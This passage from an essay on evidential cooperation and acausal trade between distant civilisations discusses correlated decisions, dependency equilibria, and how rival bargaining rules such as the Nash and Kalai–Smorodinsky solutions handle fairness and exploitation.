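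None of these arguments proves that CDT is mistaken. Using the Prisoner's Dilemma to decide the matter begs the question, because each theory has its own standard of success. Kollin (2022) acknowledges this in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. He assumes that a reasonable theory should favour cooperating with a similar opponent, and asks which theories do.

### How similar is similar enough?

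Kollin argues that functional decision theory (FDT) would secure cooperation between exact copies, but that even a small difference between two agents' programs could end it. An ideal FDT agent would need far more computing power than any real agent has, so real agents have to take shortcuts, and probably different ones. Programs that approximate FDT in different ways are different procedures, so when one agent considers changing its output, it treats the other's as fixed. Refusing to help is then better whatever the other does.

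Richard Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* describes a hypothetical science of how civilisations develop. A commenter on it argues that Alder would have reason to cooperate across the universe only with agents that also want forests, and these agents would have little to trade with it.

Kollin's own response relies on evidence instead of the kind of intervention that FDT involves. Suppose two programs each follow the ideal theory 90 per cent of the time and err independently. If neither knows in advance whether the ideal theory favours helping, and each considers both answers equally likely, their choices will match 82 per cent of the time. In the copy game, helping is then worth 1.46 and refusing 0.54. Although the programs run different procedures, each one's choice is evidence about the other's because both are trying to follow the same theory.

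This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Kollin thinks the evidence could be stronger if agents found a focal point for how to approximate a theory, though FDT would require an implausibly exact match. Agents with different amounts of computing power would also have reason to approximate the theory differently. If they instead started with simple principles and refined them over time, small initial differences might leave their choices only loosely related, and even EDT agents might fail to cooperate.

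Oesterheld thinks that correlations between agents' decisions extend well beyond near-copies because agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. An agent can follow EDT whether it wants forests or telescopes. He also doubts that our decisions are negatively correlated with those of many other agents. If you thought that 0.1 per cent of agents cooperated and then learned that one randomly chosen agent did, you would normally raise your estimate. Mathematics also limits how much the members of a large group can disagree with one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. But even if most correlations are positive, some may be much stronger than others.

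This matters because Alder's decision is also evidence about other agents who want forests. Each forest agent that helps gives up 1 unit of what Alder values, while each telescope agent that helps adds 3. If Alder's decision to help raises the probability that each forest agent helps by *f* and that each telescope agent helps by *t*, and there are equally many of both, Alder benefits only if 3*t* is greater than *f*. If the forest agents are near-copies whose choices always match Alder's, *f* is 1 and *t* must be above one third. If *f* is 1 but *t* is only 1 per cent, there must be more than 33 telescope agents for every forest agent to make helping worthwhile for Alder.

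A larger universe does not improve that ratio if both kinds increase in the same proportion. Ten million more cooperators are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because it matters whose values they share. In Treutlein's model, agents who would never cooperate make no difference in a large enough population, but doubts about a particular kind of agent reduce that kind's weight in any bargain.

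When there are few agents, adding more does strengthen the case for cooperation. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two kinds of agents with different values, and each agent can produce either 3 units for its own values only or 2 units for both. With one partner, who is equally likely to be of either kind, cooperating is worth at most 4 and refusing at least 4.5, even if all choices match. With ten partners, the figures become 22 and 18. A cooperating agent always gives up 1 unit for its own values, and this loss matters more when it has only one partner.

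### Where ECL becomes acausal trade

In the simplest picture of ECL, Alder predicts what Birch will do if Alder helps and what Birch will do if Alder doesn't, then picks the better option. Acausal trade is closer to a conditional offer. Alder models Birch, finds that Birch will build forests only for agents who would build telescopes in return, and decides to be such an agent. Birch does the same with its model of Alder. Treutlein treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which similarity between the agents replaces this mutual modelling. He thinks humans might be capable of ECL, but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

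However, Alder can't first determine what its helping would indicate about Birch and then decide whether to help. It has to predict what a similar mind would conclude in Birch's position, but that mind is trying to work out what Alder would conclude. How Alder decides to respond to Birch may affect what it should expect of Birch, so the belief that was supposed to guide its choice already depends partly on that choice. For this reason, Treutlein draws no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade, and he considers it sensible to think about both evidence and hypothetical bargaining.

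This circularity also raises a practical objection. In a comment on an earlier draft of Treutlein's paper, Max Daniel connected it with his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans, and said that writing on ECL had paid it too little attention. Even if a pair of matching beliefs would make cooperation rational, a human would still have to find out which beliefs a similar mind in a different situation would reach. Treutlein replies that people need some beliefs about other agents even though nobody has solved the underlying problems, and that they can try to improve those beliefs.

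Another commenter on Ngo's post is more optimistic, pointing out that ordinary trade already relies on rough predictions of what others will do. However, traders usually find out when their predictions are wrong, while Alder never will.

### An equilibrium for agents whose choices are linked

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to describe what ECL agents could consistently believe and do. In a dependency equilibrium, all players share one set of beliefs, which assigns a probability to every combination of choices. For each choice with a positive probability, the player's expected payoff given that choice must be at least as high as it would be given any other. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, players who consider changing their choice take into account what the change would indicate about the others.

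In Alder and Birch's game, suppose both believe there is a 99 per cent chance that they both help and a 1 per cent chance that neither does. Alder then expects 2 if it helps and 0 if it refuses. Helping is better, so they have no reason to leave a 1 per cent chance of refusing. But if we remove that chance, their beliefs no longer determine what would happen if Alder refused. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that calculating this would require dividing by zero. Spohn's definition avoids the problem by treating certainty as the limit of beliefs that give every choice at least a small probability. At each step towards that limit, each agent still expects to be refused if it refuses, so mutual help is a dependency equilibrium.

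Spohn showed for two-player games that any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein extends the result to many players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. The proof constructs beliefs that assign almost all of the probability to everyone keeping the chosen bargain, and nearly all of the remainder to everyone playing the Nash equilibrium. A player that departs from the bargain should therefore expect the others to play the Nash equilibrium. By definition, it can then do no better than its Nash equilibrium payoff, and the bargain gives it at least that much.

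Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games, where players may keep almost any beneficial agreement because they fear retaliation. Unreachable agents cannot retaliate, so the connection between their choices has to sustain the agreement instead. Treutlein shows that if the players' choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. In games like Alder and Birch's, everyone then goes back to serving their own values.

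The theorem puts very few limits on the bargain. If Alder helps at level *a*, Birch can help at any level from a third of *a* to three times *a*, up to its full capacity, and both sides will do at least as well as if neither had helped. Full help from both sides is a dependency equilibrium, and so is full help from Alder with half-capacity help from Birch. Both sides helping at a tenth of their capacity is also an equilibrium, although it wastes most of the possible gain.

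*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) suggests that this abundance is typical. The Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, whereas its dependency equilibria lie in a high-dimensional space. The paper also develops a narrower concept that permits only certain connections between players' choices. This could rule out some bargains, but Alder would first have to know how its choices are connected with those of strangers.

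*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that every one of Spohn's dependency equilibria can be expressed in a wider theory of learning agents that are part of the world they are trying to predict. However, the proof builds the agents' expectations from the equilibrium it starts with, so it does not explain how strangers would come to share them. Treutlein considers it too restrictive to assume shared beliefs without something that could produce them, such as repeated dealings or mutual simulation. Spohn thought of linked choices as the result of earlier interactions between the players. Alder and Birch have never interacted, so the link between their choices has to come from the similarity of their reasoning.

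Similarity between players' decision procedures is least informative when their circumstances differ. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who use nearly the same decision procedure but own different cakes. They know each other's tastes and can send each other cake, but they can't communicate.

| Player | Starts with | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
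| First | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

If all three players keep what they have, their payoffs are 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld suggests an exchange that leaves the first player with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second with one strawberry cake and the third with two vanilla cakes, which raises the payoffs to 5, 4 and 2. If the first player also sends its strawberry cake to the second, the payoffs are 4, 8 and 2, and everyone is still better off than without any exchange. Infinitely many other exchanges would also benefit all three.

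The first player cannot decide whether to send its strawberry cake just from knowing that the other two reason as it does, because neither of them faces the same decision. Oesterheld says it is unclear what the first player's choice would be correlated with. If one exchange stood out to all three players, each could expect the others to do their part, and the first player would know whether to send the cake.

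## Which division would stand out as fair?

To choose among exchanges that would benefit them both, Alder and Birch have to decide how much of one side's utility to give up for a unit of the other's. Economists have proposed several rules for this. Treutlein uses an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that makes the rules easy to compare.

Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's projects or on Bob's, and both care about the results wherever they occur. *A* and *B* are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's projects. Her utility is *A* + *B*, and his is √(2(10 − *A*)) + √(2(5 − *B*)). Spending on Bob's projects has diminishing returns. The first half unit that Alice spends on them raises his utility by 1, but raising it by another 1 takes one and a half more units.

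Without a deal, both spend everything on themselves, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is wasteful, because the last unit Bob spends on himself does little for him, while the first unit Alice spent on him would do a lot. They reach the Pareto frontier when each spends the same amount on Bob. If that amount is *s*, Alice gets 15 − 2*s* and Bob gets 2√(2*s*). Alice can get up to 12.5 without leaving Bob worse off than with no deal, and Bob can get up to 4.47 without leaving Alice worse off. Alice can therefore gain at most 2.5, and Bob at most 1.31.

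In the table below, *g* stands for a party's gain over the disagreement point and *m* for its largest possible gain.

| Rule | Which efficient outcome it selects | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash | Largest *g*(Alice) × *g*(Bob) | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | *g*(Alice)/*m*(Alice) = *g*(Bob)/*m*(Bob) | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Equal gains | *g*(Alice) = *g*(Bob) | 10.89 | 4.05 |
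| Raw sum | Largest total utility | 14 | 2 |
| Normalised sum | Largest *g*(Alice)/*m*(Alice) + *g*(Bob)/*m*(Bob) | 11.36 | 3.82 |

The raw sum leaves Bob worse off than no deal, so he would refuse it. It also depends on the scale used to measure utility. Multiplying Bob's utility by ten changes nothing about what he wants, but the largest total then comes from spending all 15 units on him, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 7.63 on his original scale. The equal gains outcome moves less, from (10.89, 4.05) to (12.15, 3.38). The other three rules give the same outcomes as before.

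On this frontier, giving Bob one more unit takes from Alice half as many units as he already has. The Nash outcome therefore implies an exchange rate of about 1.92 units of Alice's utility for one of Bob's, while equal gains implies 2.03 and the raw sum implies 1. As Treutlein points out, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, and the rules differ in how they set the weights.

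### What the axioms require

Nash derives his solution from four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, and if the problem is symmetric, the parties must gain equally. Rescaling a party's utility must make no difference. Finally, removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice. Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

We can follow the proof using Alice and Bob. The Nash outcome gives them gains of 1.31 and 0.68, and we can choose new units in which each of these gains equals 1. In those units, no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2, because if one did, a small step towards it would increase the product. If Alice and Bob could instead reach every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less, the problem would be symmetric, so the fair and efficient outcome would be a gain of 1 each. Removing the extra options gives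 us the real problem again, and since 1 each is still available, it must still be the choice.

The Nash outcome, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, is also the point where a small change that raises one party's gain by 1 per cent lowers the other's by about 1 per cent. Percentages don't depend on units, so strangers can apply this test without a common scale. At the equal-gains outcome, taking 1 per cent of Bob's gain would raise Alice's by about 2 per cent, so the Nash solution gives Alice more than equal gains would.

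In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a solution that kept Nash's first three conditions and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. Under this condition, if new options become available to two parties and one party's best possible result stays the same, the other party must end up no worse off than before.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions almost coincide for Alice and Bob, but they can also differ widely. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 to divide, each values their share at a constant rate, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Both solutions give 50 each. Now suppose that Bob cannot use more than 50. The Nash solution is still (50, 50), because that division remains available and the cap only removes other options. But Bob's largest possible gain is now half of Alice's, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 66.7 and Bob 33.3, which is two thirds of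 each person's maximum.

Bob could reasonably complain that he has lost a third of his share because he can't use something he was never going to get. Alice could reasonably answer that an equal split satisfies him completely but gives her only half of what she could use.

The Nash solution has its own awkward case, in which better options leave one person worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach utilities of (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) and any mixture of these and no deal, which is worth 0 to both. Nash gives them 75 each. Then (100, 70) also becomes possible. Whatever utility Alice gets, Bob can now have at least as much as he could before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so Bob loses 5 units and would have reason to hide the new option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would instead give them about 77 each after the change.

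| Rule | Unaffected by rescaling | Unaffected by losing unchosen options | New options never hurt a party when the other's best result is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal gains | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raw sum | No | Yes | No |
| Normalised sum | Yes | No | No |

No efficient and symmetric rule has a "yes" in all three columns, because Nash proved that only his solution satisfies the first two, and it fails the third. Agents who cannot compare their utilities therefore have to give up one of two reasonable conditions, and they all have to choose the same one.

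### Normalising and adding

Oesterheld suggests that everyone who cooperates across the universe should maximise the same compromise utility function. His only requirement is that this function rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does. A theorem by Harsanyi then implies that the function must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

Maximising the sum has a practical advantage for agents who cannot communicate. If what happens in one region does not change the value of what happens in another, each civilisation can do this locally without knowing what the others are doing. A plan that assigned each civilisation a different task could fail badly if a few misunderstood it.

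The weights are harder to choose. Oesterheld argues that an agent should not choose weights that favour its own values, because if every agent does this, they can all do worse. This happened to Alder and Birch when each split the gains equally in its own units.

He considers scoring each party's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, then adding the scores. But if a millionaire and a beggar do this, the millionaire might devote half her fortune to the beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back. The method can also fail between equals. One agent might care mainly about a state of the world that is almost never attainable, while another divides all states into good and bad. Most decisions would barely change the first agent's score but could move the second's from 0 to 1, so the compromise would nearly always serve the second.

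Oesterheld therefore proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He acknowledges that this leaves open whether to measure the gain against a world with no compromise or one where only this agent refuses, and whether agents who contribute more should gain more. Comparing gains also requires a common scale. He thinks an error in that scale does less harm than it would with a raw sum, because everyone still gains something. However, suitable weights may not exist. In his cake example, the owners' utilities rise at a constant rate with the amount of each flavour they get. Unless there is a tie, maximising the weighted sum then gives all of each flavour to the owner with the highest weighted value for it, so at least one of the three owners gets no cake whatever the weights.

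One promising line of research he mentions is scaling the parties' utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, this gives every party the same voting power.

Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can leave a party worse off than no deal. In his example, two players each get 0 without a compromise, and the first player loses at least 1 in every other outcome. Variance normalisation selects an outcome where the first player loses 1 and the second gains 3. The counterexample is weaker than it appears, because the second player has nothing to offer the first, so there is no bargain to make. A supporter of the method could exclude such cases.

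The objection still applies in the fifteen-unit example, where both sides can gain. If we treat every amount that Alice and Bob could spend on each other as equally likely, equalising the variances makes one unit of Bob's utility worth 2.5 of Alice's. Maximising the sum then gives Alice 8.75 and Bob 5, but Alice would get 10 by refusing.

The normalised sum in the tables avoids this problem by considering only outcomes that leave nobody worse off. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, offers two arguments for it. The first concerns an arbitrator who ranks bargaining rules. She prefers a rule that is sometimes better for someone and never worse for anyone, and she values a random choice between two rules at their average. She is also indifferent between always giving the whole surplus to one party and always giving it to another. Pivato proves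 that the normalised sum is the only rule that no such arbitrator ranks below another. The result depends heavily on the last condition, which makes one party's largest possible gain morally equivalent to the other's.

In Pivato's second argument, a society chooses one rule for a long series of future bargains, and each member is equally likely to occupy any position in them. For a certain class of random bargains, the normalised sum gives members a higher expected utility than any other rule unaffected by rescaling. This seems relevant to a universal standard, which would have to cover many bargains. But Alice may already know that she is unusually rich or that her tastes are easy to satisfy, and then she has no reason to give every position equal weight.

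The normalised sum also depends strangely on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Bob's utility cannot go above 3.9, which is more than the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or normalised-sum outcomes gave him. The Nash solution still gives him 3.84. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers him from 3.85 to 3.65. The normalised sum raises him from 3.82 to the full 3.9, because his largest possible gain has shrunk and each unit of it now counts for more. Two agents could therefore agree that Bob's best possible result should affect his share, but disagree about whether lowering that result should raise or lower the share.

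### When should the parties apply the rule?

A fair division can also depend on what the parties know when they choose it. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share control of a cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. The machine makes only one flavour, and they will find out which tomorrow. Each will then choose between a button that sends itself some cake and a button that sends the other agent 20 per cent more than that.

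Suppose both flavours are equally likely, the smaller amount is one cake, and a cake is worth 2 units of utility in an agent's favourite flavour and 1 in the other. If both keep their own cake, each can expect 1.5 units. If they decide today to maximise the sum of their utilities, whoever prefers the flavour will get all 2.2 cakes, so each can expect 2.2 units. However, if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gives away its cake and receives nothing.

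If they wait until they know the flavour, an arrangement that benefits only one of them no longer looks fair. Oesterheld suggests that they would then adjust the weights so that each sends its cake to the other and gets 1.2 cakes. This is worth only 1.8 to each when viewed from the day before. He concludes that agents should commit to their weights before they learn such facts.

Replacing the sum with the Nash solution still leaves the fair division unsettled, because the result depends on when the agents apply it. If they apply it today, before learning the flavour, all the cake goes to whoever prefers that flavour. If they apply it tomorrow, when they know the flavour, they get 1.2 cakes each. Treutlein notes that bargainers can include their uncertainty in the Nash solution by using expected utilities, but they still need to agree on whose uncertainty to use, and at what point. When the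 machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover sends its cake away in either case, but it gets something back only if the other agent applied the rule after learning the flavour.

### Should the stronger party get more?

Armstrong thinks a bargaining rule must reflect power or powerful agents will reject it. In a 2013 blog post, *Gains from trade*, he imagines a galaxy-spanning republic negotiating with a slug that may own one leaf. A rule that weighted their preferences equally might give the slug a large part of the galaxy's production.

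Armstrong sets each party's utility at 0 for no deal and at 1 for complete control over the other's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of their utilities. Controlling the slug would gain the republic at most a leaf, so that leaf counts for as much as everything the slug could gain by controlling a galaxy. Armstrong calls this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. He prefers it to the Nash solution, whose product of utilities he says "makes no intrinsic sense at all", and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which he thinks generally sacrifices expected utility for fairness.

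For Alice and Bob, however, the result resembles the raw sum. Alice could get 15 if she controlled Bob's spending, and Bob could get 7.63 if he controlled Alice's. Armstrong's rule gives Alice 13.75 and Bob 2.24, so Bob would do better to refuse and keep the 3.16 he gets without a deal. If we allow only deals that leave nobody worse off, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob still gets 3.16, so she takes the entire gain.

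Armstrong accepts that a party will sometimes lose, but he thinks this will be rare, and he notes that nobody can lose more than the most it could have gained on the normalised scale. An agent that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to gain more from the deals that favour it than it loses from the others. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side *h* on this scale, Armstrong's rule gives the two sides at least 2*h* in total, so an agent equally likely to be on either side expects at least *h*.

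Commenters on the post found two problems with this argument. One pointed out that the scale changes with each partner, so an agent cannot simply add its normalised gains from different encounters. Wei Dai gave an example in which Alice and Carol both value resources at a constant rate, and Armstrong's rule gives everything to whichever of them owns slightly more. Another commenter added that if Alice were the richer one, she might turn down a windfall for both of them in case it left Carol with more than her.

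Armstrong replied that such extreme results depend on constant returns, which he considers unusual, and that he was assuming maximum ignorance about future partners. But a rule that can reverse the whole outcome after a tiny change in resources would be dangerous for agents who must guess what their partners own. If Alice and Carol each thought the other was slightly richer, each would give everything away.

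### Can the options themselves supply a scale?

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, try to find a common scale without using how strongly either party feels. They measure an outcome's value to a party by the share of all possible outcomes that the party ranks no higher. An outcome that is at least as good as 80 per cent of the possibilities for one party and 60 per cent for the other has values of 0.8 and 0.6. The fair compromise is the outcome that makes the lower of the two values as high as possible.

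In one of their examples, two people choose a policy between 0 and 1. One person's ideal is 0.1. The other's ideal is 0.5, and this person minds a move to the left twice as much as an equal move to the right. The midpoint of their ideals is 0.3, but the compromise is 0.375, which each person ranks at least as high as 62.5 per cent of policies.

Echenique and Núñez also design a procedure, the multimatum, for reaching the compromise. The first party proposes a set of outcomes. The second either picks one of them or replies with its own set, which must be at least as large, and the first party then makes the final choice. The size requirement gives the first party a reason to offer a generous set, because a small one would let the second reply with a few options that suited only itself. Under fairly mild conditions, the equilibrium outcome is always a compromise in their sense. An outsider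 could run the procedure without knowing what either party wanted.

Only parties who can exchange proposals could use the procedure, but distant agents might still adopt the scale. The scale as it stands would suit them poorly, partly because it covers only two parties and includes no disagreement point. In the fifteen-unit example, if we treat equal ranges of spending as equally large, the compromise gives Bob about 5.3 and Alice about 7.9, so Alice would rather keep her 10.

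A deeper difficulty is how to measure the size of a set of outcomes. Alder might compare sets by the area of forest they involve, and Birch by the number of telescopes. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable choice of measure can make any efficient outcome the compromise, as long as it is neither party's favourite. They say that the measure should be natural and accepted, and leave deriving it from first principles to future work. Strangers who share no accepted measure would have to pick one arbitrarily, so this method replaces the arbitrary choice of units with another arbitrary choice.

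### How strong is the case for the Nash solution?

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the most likely focal point for agents who cannot communicate, because it is simple and follows from axioms that similar agents elsewhere could also find. He describes this as a judgement about psychology that no equilibrium analysis supports.

He finds one further axiom especially appealing. It says that if many parties have agreed on a division, and some of them reopen talks among themselves while everyone else's payoffs stay fixed, they must always confirm the original division. Terje Lensberg showed that this axiom can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives and the result is still the Nash solution. The axiom would be useful in a bargain among countless civilisations, because neighbours who examined only their own part of the deal would have no reason to change it.

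The Nash solution also emerges from models of actual negotiation. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the best known, two players take turns making offers, and talks may collapse after each rejection. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein hopes that a theory of bargaining without contact would give similar results. But in Rubinstein's model, delay and the risk of breakdown push the players to agree, and agents who cannot communicate face neither. The model can also produce unequal shares, because a less patient player has a weaker bargaining position.

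By comparison, Treutlein considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution harder to justify when there are more than two parties. He finds one set of axioms for that case contrived. It includes a restricted version of independence that applies only when everyone's best possible gains keep the same proportions, and it requires that each of *n* parties get at least 1/*n* of its best possible gain. The solution also has more than one version. The fifteen-unit table takes Bob's largest possible gain from deals that leave Alice no worse off, as Pivato does. Treutlein's definition uses Bob's best result anywhere in the feasible set, including deals that ruin Alice, which moves the outcome from (11.30, 3.85) to (10.96, 4.02). The Nash solution doesn't require this choice, so it is easier for strangers to apply in the same way.

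Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival when he searched Google Scholar. He concedes that this may be partly because Nash was famous and his solution came first. All those papers were written on one planet by people who read one another's work, so they are weak evidence of what independent thinkers would discover. The rival rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, is also easy to state, and arguably more natural than multiplying gains. Economists found it just 25 years after Nash's, which is a very short time if the question is what civilisations will believe after thousands of years of thought.

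The number of axiom systems doesn't settle much either. Pivato's arbitrator also has plausible principles, and they lead to the normalised sum. In the Michigan experiments, students came to regard whatever they had practised as fair, which gives no support to the idea that one of these rules is especially obvious to people. An agent who finds Nash's conditions convincing has some reason to expect similar agents to agree, but an agent who believes in monotonicity can reason the same way.

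Nash's symmetry condition is also open to dispute. Treutlein accepts it but notes that it ignores who contributed what. Without it, the remaining conditions allow a family of solutions that maximize the product of the parties' gains after raising each gain to a power. If these powers are proportional to resources, at two to one, Alice gets 11.70 and Bob gets 3.63. Equal powers may seem the obvious choice to two strangers who know nothing about each other, but proportional powers are also a plausible choice once they know that one of them supplies most of the resources.

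Treutlein's last argument concerns parties who share the same values. Suppose two players have identical utility functions, so they always gain together, and a third wants something else. Cooperation creates one unit of utility to divide. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first two half of this surplus, and the Nash solution gives them two thirds. Treutlein considers the Nash result fairer because it takes into account that they are two players. Similarly, Harsanyi and Selten extended the Nash solution to bargainers who are unsure of each other's types, and their version gives more weight to the more probable types.

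However, this makes the division depend on how we count the players. In the same example, nine players who share the same values would together get nine tenths of the surplus, and a billion would get nearly all of it. If Alder has a billion citizens who all want forests, Alder might count them separately, while Birch might count each civilisation as one player. Both could apply Nash's formula correctly and still expect very different divisions.

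## What happens when agents disagree about what is fair?

Alder might be convinced that the Nash solution is fair, while Birch is convinced that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is. Each could point to reasonable axioms. If each holds out for its own division, they lose everything they could have gained. But if Alder always gives way, other civilisations have a reason to adopt whichever principles give Alder the least. Yudkowsky looked for a policy between these two extremes in the 2013 post that introduced the "Galactic Schelling Point".

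### Which unfair deals to accept

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* starts with two agents who can read each other's source code and play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Without a deal, they defect in every round and get a total of 8 each. If they always cooperate, they get 12 each, which Yudkowsky treats as the fair outcome.

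Suppose you read the other agent's code and find that it will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Accepting would gain you 1 unit, but Yudkowsky thinks you should obviously refuse. Other agents can read your code too, and if they see that you accept (9, 14), they will never offer you (12, 12).

He calls an agent exploitable if it accepts less than its fair share while the other side gets more than its fair share. An unexploitable agent gets less than its fair share only if the other side does too. If bargaining fails, it gets less than its no-deal payoff only if the other side also gets less than its own, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

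Once you know the fair outcome, this test doesn't require a common scale, because you compare each side's payoff only with that side's own fair share. But you do need to know a lot about the other side, including its alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a customer wants to pay an unfairly low price for paperclips. Selling the customer only half as many at that price is no penalty if a shop next door will sell them the other half on the same terms.

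The harder case is an agent that sincerely believes (11, 13) is fair. It finds your proposal of (12, 12) as insulting as you found (9, 14). (This game cannot produce (11, 13), because each unit you give up raises the other agent's payoff by at most two thirds of a unit, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) If you accept (11, 13), the other agent gets 13 for holding its view, when it would have got 12 for holding yours. Others then have a reason to hold that view, or to pretend to. If you refuse to deal, you both get 8.

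Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like (10, 11) instead. You get 10, which is less than you think is fair, but the other agent gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you. Disagreeing left it worse off, so you have not encouraged anyone to imitate it. The other agent can reason the same way, since it thinks you deserve 11 and you got 10. Both of you regret the waste, but you both still get more than 8.

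More generally, each agent prepares a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, the list runs (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so each step is worse for both sides but hurts the agent making the list more. The agents then look for an outcome both can accept, and they should find one between their starting points unless one of them has a wildly skewed idea of fairness. An agent may also end its list well above the no-deal outcome if the terms become too lopsided.

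### Why everyone might keep to the same standard

Yudkowsky argues that when agents bargain this way, everyone has an incentive to "obey the Galactic Schelling Point", a shared standard of fairness. If you shift your idea of fairness in your own favour, you do worse against any opponent whose list stays the same, because each further step of disagreement lowers your payoff. If you become more willing to accept unfair terms, you also do worse against opponents who are looking for someone to exploit.

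A comment on the post, which another reader took to be Yudkowsky's, extends this argument to a whole population. Most agents consider some outcome *N* fair, but a few will accept worse terms. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that *N* is (12, 12) and the few pliable agents will accept 9, leaving their partner 14. Anyone who demands 14 then gets 2 units more than *N* gives whenever they meet a pliable agent.

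If one agent will give in to a demand for 14, the demand is worth making as long as it doesn't lower your payoff against anyone else. Every agent then has a reason to make it. But when two agents who demand 14 meet, each is willing to leave the other only 9, so they get 9 each instead of 12.

A penalty can prevent this. Suppose agents who believe in (12, 12) hold anyone who demands 14 to a payoff of 11. Compared with accepting 12, an agent who demands 14 then loses 1 unit in each of these encounters and gains 2 in each encounter with a pliable agent, so the demand raises its average payoff only if more than a third of the population is pliable.

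This argument assumes that a fair point already exists and that most agents accept it. The same penalties would protect almost any other standard equally well. Suppose nearly everyone thought that the older of two civilisations should get 14 and the younger 9. A young civilisation that insisted on 12 would then be making the skewed claim, and the others would hold it to less than 9 until it gave up. The penalties can explain how a shared standard survives, much as Myerson's idea of justice keeps two people from fighting over a valuable object, but not how agents who have never met would come to share one or why it would treat them equally.

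Yudkowsky hoped that knowing how agents should use a fair point might help identify it. One commenter thought the Galactic Schelling Point was already clearly the Nash bargaining solution, with the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. The commenter called it the only reasonable rule that is unaffected by rescaling utilities, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the normalised sum are also unaffected.

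### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. You think the other agent deserves 12 and it thinks you deserve 11, so the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both of you than (10, 11). You also can't gain by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness, because your idea affects only what the other side gets. Armstrong argued that this is the best the two can do if neither may get more than the other thinks it deserves.

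We can apply the rule to a dispute over which of the two leading bargaining solutions is fair. When Alice and Bob had 100 to divide and Bob could use only 50, the Nash solution gave (50, 50) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave (66.7, 33.3). Suppose each believes in the solution that favours them, so Alice believes in Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob in Nash. Alice thinks Bob deserves 33.3 and Bob thinks Alice deserves 50, so the outcome is (50, 33.3). This wastes 16.7, but they would have wasted all 100 if each had insisted on their own solution.

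If each believes the fair solution is the one that favours the other, the rule awards 66.7 to Alice and 50 to Bob, which together exceed the 100 available. One way to resolve this is to start from what each claims for themselves, here 50 and 33.3, and increase both in proportion until they add up to 100. This gives Alice 60 and Bob 40.

The loss is small when the standards are close. In the earlier example where Alice and Bob had fifteen units to spend, the Nash solution gave them (11.31, 3.84) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (11.30, 3.85). If each again believes in the solution that favours them, they get (11.30, 3.84) and lose almost nothing. Civilisations might therefore keep most of the gains from cooperation without agreeing on exactly the same standard, as long as each could tell what the other considered fair.

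A commenter suggested giving what is left over to a third agent, so that the three together waste nothing. The commenter noted that this works only if the deal leaves somebody out. A standard meant for everyone would leave no one to receive the surplus.

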